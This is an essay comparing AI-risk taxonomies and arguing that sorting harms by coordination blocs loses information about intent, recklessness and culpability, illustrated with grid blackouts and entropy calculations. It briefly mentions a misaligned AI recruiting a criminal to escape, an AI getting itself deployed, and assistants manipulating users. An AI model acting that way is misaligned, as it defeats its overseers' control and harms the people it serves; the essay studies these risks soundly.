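# What classifying AI risk by coordination blocs loses: intent, culpability and accident

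## Sorting AI risks by kind of harm and by who can act together

Researchers sort AI risks into classes to help them decide what to study and how to prevent harm. The most common schemes sort risks by whether harm comes about because somebody misuses a system, because a system goes wrong, or because the pressures on everyone involved push them towards a bad outcome. Another way is to sort risks by who takes part and whether they can act together, as the staff of a company can and the drivers in a traffic jam cannot. The main worry about this second approach is that it may leave out who meant the harm, who deserves blame for it and what would put it right.

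*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that runs a power grid and does not know that one transmission line needs maintenance. The agent overloads the line, the line burns out and the power fails. This is an accident when classified by kind of harm, because the system did something that neither its makers nor its users intended. When risks are sorted by who can act together, the case involves only one group. The company's managers, its engineers and the agent that carries out their instructions can together decide how to run the grid and then run it that way.

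Now suppose the managers told the agent to overload the line, because a shortage would let them charge more for power from their other plants. The kind of harm changes from accident to misuse, but the group still has the same people, software and chain of command.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In early 2019, most writers on AI policy divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accepted both categories and argued for a third.

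Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with a malicious purpose. Their examples include faked video for political disruption and autonomous drones that carry explosives. They describe accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. They thought that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and that important causes often lie further back. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking schedules meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to an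 enormous harm while working as their builders intended and without anyone misusing them.

Structural harm is harm that arises from the incentives and environment in which people and AI systems act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to retaliate after a first strike. Better AI analysis of data might let a rival track a country's missiles and submarines. Fearing that it could lose them, that country would come under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. This could happen without the AI malfunctioning or taking any part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that nobody yet knows how plausible this scenario is.

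The headings differ most clearly in what change would reduce the risk. For misuse, it is a change in the malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. For accidents, it is a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Either way, better behaviour by a single agent would have made the harm much less likely. Structural harm has no such agent, and the level of risk stays roughly the same after any one of the agents involved improves. Suppose every grid operator postpones maintenance because the operator with the lowest costs wins the contracts. A more careful manager at one company might protect its lines for a year or two, then lose the contract to somebody less careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

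Accident, misuse and structural risk overlap as categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective on any risk. An accident can therefore have structural causes, as when Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake under competitive pressure before a fatal crash in 2018. Some harms can still occur without malice or incompetence, such as a loss of privacy because AI makes surveillance more useful. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what fraction of AI risk is structural. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post, nevertheless classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural and likens it to climate change.

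Later schemes keep the general idea but divide the risks differently. Shah and colleagues, whose co-authors include Dafoe, split accidents into mistakes, which are harms the AI system did not know it would cause, and misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent (on a deliberately loose reading of "knowingly"). They grouped risks that call for similar remedies, since defences against a bad human actor are quite different from defences against a bad AI actor. They also warn that the groups can overlap and do not cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would be both misalignment and misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk according to who or what bears primary responsibility. In each of these schemes, readers can infer something about somebody's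 purpose from the class of a risk, even if only that nobody had a harmful one.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

That information is fairly coarse. An accident can happen to a careful company, a sloppy company, or a company whose managers knew about the danger and carried on. Criminal law separates these cases, and its vocabulary is useful outside the courtroom too. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these run from most to least culpable. Antill (2022) describes this regime as dominant in American criminal law and notes that liability for an offence varies with the person's state of mind.

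A person acts purposely when the harmful result is their "conscious object", in the wording of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *General requirements of culpability* (2022). A person acts knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. In an example from LawShelf, a legal teaching site, Wilma puts a bomb on a plane to kill Fred and Betty, and all one hundred people on board die. She kills Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she had no wish to kill them but knew they would die.

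Recklessness requires less certainty than this. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. The risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial because people sometimes take large risks for good reasons. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* gives surgery as an example. A negligent person is not aware of the risk but should have been.

For sorting AI risks, it is enough to carry forward four terms:

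- Intent is having the harm as an aim or as a chosen means. Merely foreseeing the harm is not intent, so Wilma intended two deaths and not a hundred.
- Recklessness is consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk of harm.
- Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against.
- Culpability is the degree to which someone deserves blame for a harm, given what they intended, knew and could have done.

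The grid example illustrates all of them. Managers who overload a line to create a shortage intend the outage, because the shortage is their means to a higher price. If they overload it only to save money, knowing there is a serious chance it will fail, they are reckless. If nobody checked the maintenance records and a reasonable operator would have, they are negligent. If no reasonable inspection would have found the fault, it is hard to see why anyone should be culpable.

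Apart from the deliberate shortage, these are all accidents in the broad sense usual in writing on AI risk, because nobody intended what the system did. That sense leaves open whether anyone was careless. Some people use the word more narrowly. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, for example, sets out a similar legal ladder and keeps "accident" for the bottom rung, where nobody could have been expected to know.

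### Counting humans and AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted the problem on a different principle. They discuss technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, and they view the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans hand a task to one or more AI systems. They then count the humans and the AI systems, in that order.

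- In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, like a grid company with a single agent.
- In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder delegates to several systems. The company might have separate agents for pricing, repairs and load.
- In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders delegate to one system, as when neighbouring companies share an agent that balances their supply.
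- In multi/multi delegation, several stakeholders delegate to several systems. Here each company on a connected grid has agents of its own.

Critch and Krueger observe that much of the technical safety research before 2020 dealt with the single/single case, which involves one human and one machine, and they argue that this case would not last. Outsiders would want a share in the control of any powerful system. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, particularly if they had never expected to succeed. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would have strong reasons to reproduce what it can do. So a method that works for one human and one machine could soon have to work among many of each, and it might not. On this point, sorting risks by the number of humans and machines seems better than dividing them into misuse, accident and structure, which puts whatever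 goes wrong between many actors under one very broad heading.

The headcount itself does not record anyone's purpose. Critch and Krueger do consider what developers recognised and permitted, but in a separate decision tree. Shah and colleagues partly translate between the schemes, saying that most harms from failures of multi/multi alignment would, in their terms, be primarily structural risks. Some would be misuse instead, since two criminal gangs that pool their AI systems for a joint attack are also a case of multi/multi delegation.

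More basically, it is unclear what counts as one stakeholder. Critch and Krueger let a "single human stakeholder" be either one person or one institution, provided that the institution is aligned and organised enough internally for an AI system to model it as a single human. They say that when and how an institution meets this condition remains a research question. A well-run company with ten thousand employees might therefore count as one stakeholder, while three founders who no longer work together count as three. The number of stakeholders can also change without anyone joining or leaving. In Critch and Krueger's example, a team acts as a unified stakeholder while it builds a system, then splinters once it sees how powerful the system is.

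The same problem arises in counting AI systems. Critch and Krueger treat computing units as multiple systems when the connections within each unit are high-bandwidth and those between units are relatively low-bandwidth, though they accept that it may sometimes be useful to view the same collection as either one system or several. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes collectives of AI agents that communicate at very high bandwidth and might, at the extreme, be copies of a single base agent. In that case, counting running copies could give thousands of systems, while counting base agents would give one. On a literal reading of the bandwidth test, upgrading the network between a thousand systems could also turn them into one.

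The tests for humans and machines also differ, which is odd. Humans count as one when they are aligned and organised, and machines count as one when their connections are fast enough. A fleet of AI agents with a shared goal, a clear division of labour and slow links would count as many, although a company with the same features would count as one. Both tests look like proxies for how well the parts can act together, which matters more for risk.

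### Coordination blocs

This suggests asking directly who can act together. As a working definition, a coordination bloc is a set of people, institutions or AI systems that can settle on a common course of action and carry it out.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which governs the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet, is a bloc made up only of humans. Critch and Krueger cite it as a success of human coordination, noting that it has no formal organisational hierarchy and proceeds by "rough consensus and running code". It is hard to say whether it should count as one stakeholder or many, but much clearer that its members can agree on a protocol and put it into use.

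*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a modest example of a bloc that includes AI systems. An orchestrating agent has to produce a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. It sends one agent to find market news and company filings, a second to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to run code that analyses the trend. The orchestrator then writes up the results. Tomašev and colleagues add that such a collective might hire humans for narrow tasks while setting the objectives itself, so a bloc can include both humans and AI systems. Critch and Krueger mention a more alarming possibility, that cooperating AI systems could become capable of bargaining collectively with states or powerful corporations.

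Under this definition, a shared goal is not enough to make a group a bloc. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "miscoordination" for agents that have a clear common objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it, and such agents are not a bloc. Causing a harm jointly is not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that systems that share models, data or instructions may all make the same error at once, with no AI directing the process. Members of a bloc do not need common values, so rivals can form a bloc on one matter and remain rivals on everything else. Membership also comes in degrees, so using blocs does not entirely remove the vagueness of the headcount. The remaining vagueness is easier to investigate, though, because evidence about how people or systems communicate, decide and comply bears directly on whether they are a bloc.

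No published classification appears to use the name "coordination blocs", and the scheme is best read as a reconstruction from several works that come close to it. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews about twenty earlier overviews and taxonomies, which sort risks by such things as timing, level of AI ability and accountability but, as Chin describes them, not by blocs. Chin's own framework treats intent and "polarity" (whether one agent or several are involved) as separate dimensions of a risk, which implies that neither can stand in for the other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has a class of "coalition-building risks" that includes tacit collusion. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) probably comes closest. It sorts risks first by whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily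 accountable for the technology, but then by what the group expected and intended. An objection to sorting by bloc alone therefore doesn't necessarily apply to any of these works.

Blocs are useful for estimating what a set of actors can do together. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety research has concentrated on individual AI systems and could miss abilities that exist only in a group. A group may be able to carry out a dangerous task even if each of its agents, tested alone, cannot. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents with heavy traffic between them, which is close to looking for blocs. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that coordination can strengthen oversight as well as amplify harmful activity, depending on the activities and institutions involved.

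Blocs also affect whether an agreement could stop a harm. If one bloc is producing it, others can negotiate with that bloc, and a single decision may be enough. If the harm comes from many actors who have no way to decide together, an agreement with one doesn't change what the rest do, so somebody has to create a way for them to decide together first. The Montreal Protocol shows that this can happen. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer, and by 1987, as Critch and Krueger recount, states had signed a treaty to ban their production. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the same treaty and say that collective norms of this kind require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish those who cross them.

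## What a bloc label leaves unsaid

An investigator who has found the bloc behind a harm knows which people and systems could have chosen differently, but she may not know what they wanted or knew. We can see how much this leaves open by keeping the bloc the same and changing only what the people in it wanted or knew.

### One company, four blackouts

Imagine a company that supplies power to a whole region and has built its own AI agents to route electricity between its lines. One hot evening, its executives tell the agents to send extra power through an ageing line until midnight. The line fails, its load shifts to the neighbouring lines, those fail as well, and two million people have no electricity for nine hours. Any of four histories could lie behind the instruction:

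- In the ordered blackout, the executives want the region to go dark. They are negotiating a contract with the regional government and hope that one bad night will make it pay more.
- In the gambled blackout, an engineer has told the executives that the line has about a one in ten chance of failing at this load. They would much prefer it to hold, but they go ahead because power from elsewhere is expensive.
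- In the neglected blackout, nobody at the company knows that the line is weak. An inspection fell due a year ago, any reasonable operator would have carried it out, and the company forgot.
- In the unlucky blackout, the company inspected the line on time and tested it at this load. A steel fitting had a flaw inside it that no reasonable inspection would have found.

These are cases of intent, recklessness, negligence and due care, but the bloc is the same in all four. An investigator would find the same patterns of communication, decision-making and compliance among these people and systems each time.

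Most people dealing with the aftermath would want to know which of the four histories was behind the blackout. A government deciding whether to leave these executives in charge of the grid might forgive an unlucky blackout, but it would be strange to forgive an ordered one. The four histories also support different guesses about next summer. Executives who forgot an inspection may well remember the next one, but executives who got a better contract because of a blackout have learned that a blackout can benefit them.

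The missing information may not be hard to find. To show that the company is a bloc, the investigator would probably read its messages and the instructions it gave its agents, and the engineer's warning would be among them. So she may learn what the executives knew while establishing that they could act together. If she then files the case only under "one bloc", the classification omits what she learned about their knowledge.

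However, a change in somebody's aims can sometimes change the bloc. If the agents are misaligned and overload the line against the company's wishes, they are no longer complying with its decisions, so the company and its agents are not one bloc on this matter. A bloc label may therefore carry some information about intent.

### The same purpose with and without a bloc

One company might deliberately cause a shortage on its own, as in the ordered blackout. The executives of three rival companies might have the same purpose and agree by telephone to switch off one line each on the same evening. For that purpose, the three companies are a single bloc.

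In a third version, the three companies never speak to each other. Each switches off one line, which would not be enough to black out the region on its own, and hopes the rest of the grid will be too weak to cope. The companies do not form a bloc, but the executives at each one still intend to cause a shortage. They can intend this without being sure it will happen.

The bloc can vary in the same way when nobody wants a blackout. One company might forget its inspection, or a dozen companies might each cut spare capacity by an amount that would be harmless if only one of them did it.

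The bloc label records whether the companies in these cases coordinated. If three companies have an agreement, somebody can overhear it, and one of the companies can back out and warn the others. Neither can happen if the companies have never spoken. A person would need to know both the bloc and whether somebody intended the shortage, because neither fact reveals the other.

### How much the label reveals about intent

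Conditional entropy gives a rough measure of the loss. Entropy is a standard measure, in bits, of how uncertain someone should be about the answer to a question. A person waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, which falls to zero when they learn the result. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns something else. Here, it measures how uncertain they should still be about whether anybody intended a harm after learning whether a single bloc produced it.

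If a question has two possible answers and one has probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The following 100 cases are invented only to show how the calculation works.

| | Somebody intended the harm | Nobody intended the harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc produced it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No single bloc produced it | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Suppose someone draws a case at random and knows nothing else about it. The chance of intent is 32 in 100, which gives an entropy of 0.904 bits. Next she learns whether there was a bloc. If there was, the chance of intent is 30 in 60. This is a coin toss, so she has exactly one bit of uncertainty. If there was no bloc, the chance is 2 in 40 and her uncertainty is only 0.286 bits. The conditional entropy weights these two figures by how often each occurs:

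0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.286 = 0.715 bits

The label has reduced the uncertainty from 0.904 to 0.715 bits, or by about a fifth, and the other four fifths are still there.

The two groups differ widely, which the average does not show. In the 40 cases without a bloc, the label almost settles whether anyone intended the harm, since nobody did in 38 of them. In the 60 cases with a bloc, the label leaves the investigator slightly more uncertain than she was before. It also does not make her best guess more accurate across all 100 cases. Without the label, she would do best to guess "nobody intended it" every time, and she would be right 68 times. With the label, she would be right in 38 of the cases without a bloc and 30 of the cases with one, also 68 in total.

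The result depends on the numbers. If somebody had intended 57 of the 60 harms with a bloc, the label would remove about 71 per cent of the uncertainty about intent and would be a good substitute for asking about it. If intent were equally common with and without a bloc, the label would remove none. Intent is probably more common where there is a bloc, since planning a harm usually takes some coordination, but finding out how much more common would require looking at real cases.

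Knowing whether a harm was intentional also does little to show whether a bloc produced it. In this example, it reduces the initial uncertainty of 0.971 bits by the same 0.190 bits, again about a fifth. Sorting by intent and sorting by bloc are therefore about equally bad guides to each other.

The label is less useful for judging culpability, because "nobody intended it" covers blackouts that came from a gamble, from neglect and from bad luck. If the 30 unintended harms with a bloc are split equally among these three, an investigator who knows there was a bloc has 1.79 bits of uncertainty about which of the four states of mind lay behind the harm. That is only slightly less than the 2 bits she would have if all four were equally likely.

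Entropy counts every confusion as equally bad, but mistaking a blackout that someone ordered for one caused by bad luck is surely worse than mistaking one caused by a gamble for one caused by neglect. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on these figures.

### A decision tree for developers

No published scheme gives quite as little information as the label in this example, but two decision trees come close. The first question in each is whether the people behind a system were unified, and a question about their state of mind follows only if they were.

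The earlier one is the tree that Critch and Krueger use to sort the ways in which AI could cause human extinction. It concerns a hypothetical kind of AI with two properties. The first is "prepotence", which means that the technology would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop it. The second is misalignment, which for this purpose means that humanity would not survive the change. Critch and Krueger ask how such a technology might come into use, and their questions lead to five types:

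- Type 1a is uncoordinated development, where no single team was primarily responsible for developing the technology.
- Type 1b is unrecognised prepotence. There was a single team, and it failed to recognise how powerful the technology was or would become.
- Type 1c is unrecognised misalignment. The team recognised the power but not that the technology was or would become misaligned.
- Type 1d is involuntary deployment. The team recognised both, and the technology came into use without its permission.
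- Type 1e is voluntary deployment, where the team permitted it.

For a single team, these types are a rough guide to culpability. Teams of types 1b and 1c did not understand what they had. A team of type 1d understood it but did not choose to release it, while a team of type 1e released it deliberately.

The guide is rough because each type still mixes people whom most of us would judge differently. Type 1b, for example, covers several ways developers might fail to recognise prepotence. Critch and Krueger say that developers might never have tried to assess it, or might have tried and got it wrong. If a system becomes prepotent only after its release, they might lack information about what it is doing, have the information but pay too little attention to it, or pay attention and still be unable to work out what is coming. Developers who ignored information they had resemble the company that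 forgot its inspection, while those who looked hard and could not have known resemble the company with the flawed fitting.

Type 1d is even more mixed. It includes accidental release, which Critch and Krueger compare to a meltdown at a nuclear plant, where somebody is responsible although nobody did it on purpose. It also includes theft by hackers, seizure by a military or terrorist group, and an AI system that acquires the goal of being deployed and finds a way to achieve it. A terrorist who seizes the code may have a definite purpose. The tree still classifies the seizure as involuntary, because its questions are about the developers, who did not agree to it.

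In type 1e, the developers may be indifferent, malicious or confused. Indifferent developers pursue some other goal that will inevitably cause extinction as a side effect. Confused developers would not normally threaten anyone, but a bad moral argument has persuaded them. The malicious example is a military or terrorist organisation that hopes to control the technology and threaten its adversaries with it. Such an organisation may intend to kill many people, but it does not intend human extinction, so with respect to extinction it looks reckless rather than malicious.

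This coarseness is understandable given the tree's purpose. Critch and Krueger wrote it for AI developers, and for each type they describe the kind of work that would help avoid it. A scientific theory for recognising prepotence would help both careless and careful teams, so Critch and Krueger had little reason to separate the two.

Type 1a has a different problem, which is that no further questions follow once a case is assigned to it. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this. They say that the other four types concern the knowledge and intentions of "the developers", and suggest that type 1a may be a better description when developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus on whether the technology is dangerous.

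They do consider the motives of separate teams elsewhere. Their second tier of risks covers social conditions that make extinction more likely, including an unsafe race between two teams. Both teams may know how hard it is to make their systems safe, and each may still move resources away from safety in order to win. This describes recklessness by people who are not acting together, but only as the background to a disaster. If the race ends in a disaster for which no single team was primarily responsible, the disaster is type 1a whatever the teams knew.

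### Six types of harm to society

Critch and Russell cover a wider range of harms, from damage to many people's mental health up to extinction. They base their taxonomy on accountability, and say that it concerns whose actions led to a risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Their tree has five questions. They ask whether there is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk to society, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types:

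- Type 1 is diffusion of responsibility, where no unified group is primarily accountable. In one of their stories, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants and police use it to choose suspects. People with a poor score can't find work, some of them steal to meet basic needs, and their arrests make the predictions look right.
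- Type 2 is an impact bigger than the creators expected. A chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in tests on individuals. Then whole groups of friends start using it, hear the same advice to get away from their stressors, and leave their jobs or colleges together.
- Type 3 is an impact worse than the creators expected. An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful.
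- Type 4 is wilful indifference. The creators anticipate harm and allow it as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit.
- Type 5 is criminal weaponisation, as when somebody adapts software for delivery drones so that they carry explosives.
- Type 6 is weaponisation by a state.

This records intent much better than a bloc label does, and it also works fairly well on the blackouts. Suppose the company expected its agents to have a major effect on society, as anyone letting them run a region's power supply would. The types are then as follows. The last column is for a blackout with the same state of mind behind it, but caused jointly by agents from many separate companies, with no unified group primarily accountable for creating them.

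| Blackout | One company built the agents | Many separate companies built them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Type 5 | Type 1 |
| Gambled | Type 4 | Type 1 |
| Neglected | Type 3 | Type 1 |
| Unlucky | Type 3 | Type 1 |

When one company is involved, only the blackouts caused by neglect and by bad luck share a category, because Critch and Russell classify by what the creators expected, not what they should have expected. When many companies are involved, all four blackouts share a category.

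The 100 invented cases give an idea of how much information this loses. Assume that all 60 cases with a bloc had a unified creator, that none of the other 40 did, and that anyone who intended a harm was among the creators. The tree then settles whether the harm was intentional in all but the 40 cases without a bloc, which leaves 0.4 × 0.286, or 0.115 bits, of uncertainty. This is a reduction of about 87 per cent from the original 0.904 bits, compared with a fifth for the bloc label. On these numbers, stopping after the first question loses little information, because intended harm without a bloc is so rare.

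A bloc label may reveal less about recklessness than about intent, because many people need some coordination to cause a harm on purpose but none to notice a danger and carry on. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 cases without a bloc, somebody knew there was a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Then a reader who learns that a case is type 1 still has one full bit of uncertainty about whether this happened, the same as for a coin toss. So if these trees lose much, they probably lose more information about who knowingly took a risk than about who intended harm.

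The first question in each tree is not exactly about blocs in the sense used here. Two rival laboratories that agree to delay their releases are a bloc in this sense, but neither is primarily accountable for what the other builds. The questions are still close enough to raise the same difficulty, because if the answer is that nobody was unified, no further questions follow about what anybody knew or wanted.

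### Can many creators have an intent?

Critch and Russell explain why they stop there in a short criticism of Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which sorts dangerous AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. A system might become dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment, or independently, by modifying itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways. Critch and Russell call the taxonomy useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes a unified intention among a system's creators. If several AI systems are involved and their makers had different objectives, there might be no well-defined "creator's intent".

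This reading of Yampolskiy is only partly fair. He recognizes that people who work on the same system may want different things. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the necessary access, he writes, might make a system unsafe on purpose before its release. He also considers hackers who take over a system after its release and users who order it to do something illegal. In most of these cases somebody is acting against the creators, but he still counts the act as deliberate. He also notes that groups of collaborating AIs may be dangerous even if each AI is safe alone.

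The criticism does apply to where Yampolskiy puts these groups. He mentions them under systems that become dangerous independently after deployment, a category that doesn't involve anyone's purpose. A reader could not tell whether the makers of the separate systems had any idea what would happen when the systems interacted. His taxonomy classifies how an AI became hazardous, which works best for a single AI with a single history. Even then, the headings don't always indicate intent reliably. One of his examples of a mistake is an AI that works exactly as its designers intended but that people in another society regard as malevolent.

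A dozen companies with different objectives plausibly have no joint intent. Adding up their separate aims would not produce one, and it would be misleading to write that "the creators" wanted a blackout because two of the twelve did. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge, since the other five types presuppose an accountable institution and there may not be one. They wanted a tree that covers every possible case, like the fault trees safety engineers use, and Critch recommended the paper partly as an argument for identifying risks exhaustively. A tree can be exhaustive without recording everything of interest, so these omissions are not a mistake in their logic.

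But the absence of a joint intent does not mean that nobody had an intent. In Critch and Krueger's example of type 1a, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for machine learning development. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group is solely responsible, and since nobody coordinated to make the combined system safe, it is quite likely to be misaligned.

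In their example, Critch and Krueger add that some members of each group might have known this could happen and kept working anyway because of local incentives. They compare this to countries that go on producing carbon emissions.

We can fill in the details in other ways. Perhaps nobody in either group could have foreseen the combination. Perhaps Group B skipped a routine review of what the new algorithm might do in other people's systems, which would have revealed the danger. Or perhaps one person in Group B had studied Group A's system and released the algorithm because she wanted the result. All three versions are type 1a, and the two groups have no joint intent in any of them. But in each version there is an answer to what particular people knew and wanted, and an investigator could look for it in sources such as messages and review documents.

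People within a single company can disagree too, but there Critch and Russell classify the case despite the disagreement. Their story for type 4 concerns a company called X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to attract users by causing problems among them that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that there are too few checks on whether the process benefits users. One employee brings in outside auditors, who can't make sense of the system and find no fault, and X-corp carries on. Some people at X-corp evidently saw a problem, while others either didn't see it or didn't care, but the case still counts as wilful indifference by the creators.

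There is some reason to treat X-corp differently from Groups A and B. X-corp has managers who could hear the complaint and decide how to respond, so it makes some sense to speak of what the company chose, especially if a company can be a group agent with judgments of its own. Groups A and B have no shared managers, so a worried engineer in Group A cannot complain to anyone who could decide for both. This is a good reason not to describe the pair as indifferent, but it still makes sense to ask about each group separately, since each presumably has managers of its own.

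A more serious objection is that knowledge may add little to blame when nobody could have acted on it. In another of Critch and Russell's stories for type 1, competing companies hand over more and more of their management to software, and those that keep humans in central roles fall behind. Eventually a network of automated companies can supply all its own needs, and it begins to use up resources that humans depend on. By the time everyone is certain of this, the companies' facilities are too widespread and necessary to shut down. A manager who had foreseen this and refused to automate would probably have lost her business without changing the outcome. Culpability depends on what a person could have done as well as what she knew, so it is unclear how much blame the manager would deserve if she had automated.

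Stopping at the first question would lose little that matters morally if every case of type 1 were like this, but groups A and B are not. Either of them could have prevented the disaster, at least for a while, by holding back its own release. The harm is therefore not structural, even though nobody was in charge of the whole. "No single team was responsible" thus covers both harms that nobody could have stopped alone and harms that several people could each have stopped alone. Knowledge of the danger is much more damning when someone could have stopped the harm alone.

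One could extend the trees by asking about every participant's state of mind, but the number of types would grow very fast. With four possible states of mind, two groups allow 16 combinations and ten groups allow more than a million. Recording intent separately from who was unified is more practical, as Chin's seven dimensions do and as *The AI risk repository* (2024) does when it codes intent for risks that involve many agents. An investigator could also shorten the work by starting with the participants who could have prevented the harm alone. In the example of Groups A and B, that means asking both groups what they knew before they released anything. In the story of the automated companies, it may mean asking almost nobody, or only the few people who could have acted before the network became self-sufficient.

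## Moral responsibility when many people and AI systems act together

An investigator who knows who could act together and what each of them knew still has to decide whom to blame. Some blocs are not the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Belonging to a bloc is also not enough to make someone blameworthy, because its members may have done very different things, and some may have tried to stop it.

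### Group agents and shared intentions

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups are agents in their own right, over and above their members. Building on their joint work, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent:

- It has something like beliefs about how things are.
- It has something like goals for how it would like things to be.
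- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A company or a court can meet these conditions even if its members disagree about what it should do. List thinks such agents are real mainly because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. He accepts that this justification is provisional.

Being an agent is not enough to deserve blame, since a cat is an agent too. List adds three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible". The agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, it must have reasonable access to the information it needs, and it must control what it chooses. He thinks well-organised companies can meet all three, and mentions that many have ethics committees and compliance departments. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, argued in 2019 that neither collective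 agents nor robots can be morally responsible.

Michael Bratman's 1993 account of shared intention doesn't require any agent beyond the people themselves. Suppose two neighbours intend to paint a house together. On Bratman's account, each intends that they paint it, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. Their plans wouldn't fit together if one insisted on painting the whole house red and the other insisted on blue. All of this is also common knowledge between them. They may have different reasons for wanting the house painted.

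The three rival power companies that agreed by telephone to switch off one line each probably have a shared intention in this sense. They needn't be a group agent, because their executives may share a plan without forming an organisation that has beliefs and goals of its own.

A bloc can also lack both. Imagine that a dozen small power companies each set their AI agents to cut supply to factories whenever grid frequency falls below a certain level. Each company chose that level because it saw the others using it. They have settled on a common course, much as drivers settle on one side of the road, and their agents can carry it out. But the companies have no joint beliefs or goals, and each manager intends only that her own company follow the signal, not that "we" do anything. List similarly says that workers who strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good may act jointly,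 and even share intentions, without forming a new agent.

Now suppose the frequency dips one night, all twelve companies cut supply at once, and the sudden fall in demand damages the grid more than the dip would have. The companies did not form a group agent or share a plan, so any blame has to depend on what people at each company knew, or should have known, about twelve simultaneous cuts.

Even when the bloc is a group agent, its members don't all necessarily share the blame. List argues that members are responsible for what a group agent does only to the extent that they played certain roles, such as knowingly and willingly enacting the decision, authorising it as a director or owner, or designing the organisation that made it. A technician who repaired the company's lines belongs to the same bloc as the executives who ordered the blackout, but she played none of these roles in it.

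### Three directors vote on a release

A board of three directors is about to release an AI system for running power grids. They agree that they should stop the release if a failure would be serious and the testing was inadequate, and otherwise go ahead. They vote as follows.

| | Would a failure be serious? | Was testing inadequate? | Stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
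| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's judgments are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board accepts each of the reasons for stopping by two votes to one, and releases the system anyway by the same margin. List and Pettit (2002) call this a discursive paradox. They prove, roughly, that a voting rule can't guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it handles any consistent combination of views, gives every member equal weight and treats every question alike.

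A board can avoid this problem by giving up one of these features. For example, it might vote only on the two reasons and let those votes determine the decision. This board would stop the release, even though two of its three directors want to go ahead.

Suppose the board releases the system, A turns out to have been right about both questions, and a city loses power for a week. Taken as a single agent, the board looks reckless, because it accepted that a failure would be serious and that testing was inadequate, and released the system anyway. Yet no director who voted for release held both beliefs. Cases like this persuade some philosophers that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is.

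One difficulty is that the board's state of mind depends on which questions it votes on. If the minutes record votes on all three questions, they are close to an admission of recklessness. If the directors voted only on the release, it is doubtful that the board accepted anything about testing. The directors believe the same things either way, so a very large difference in blame would be strange.

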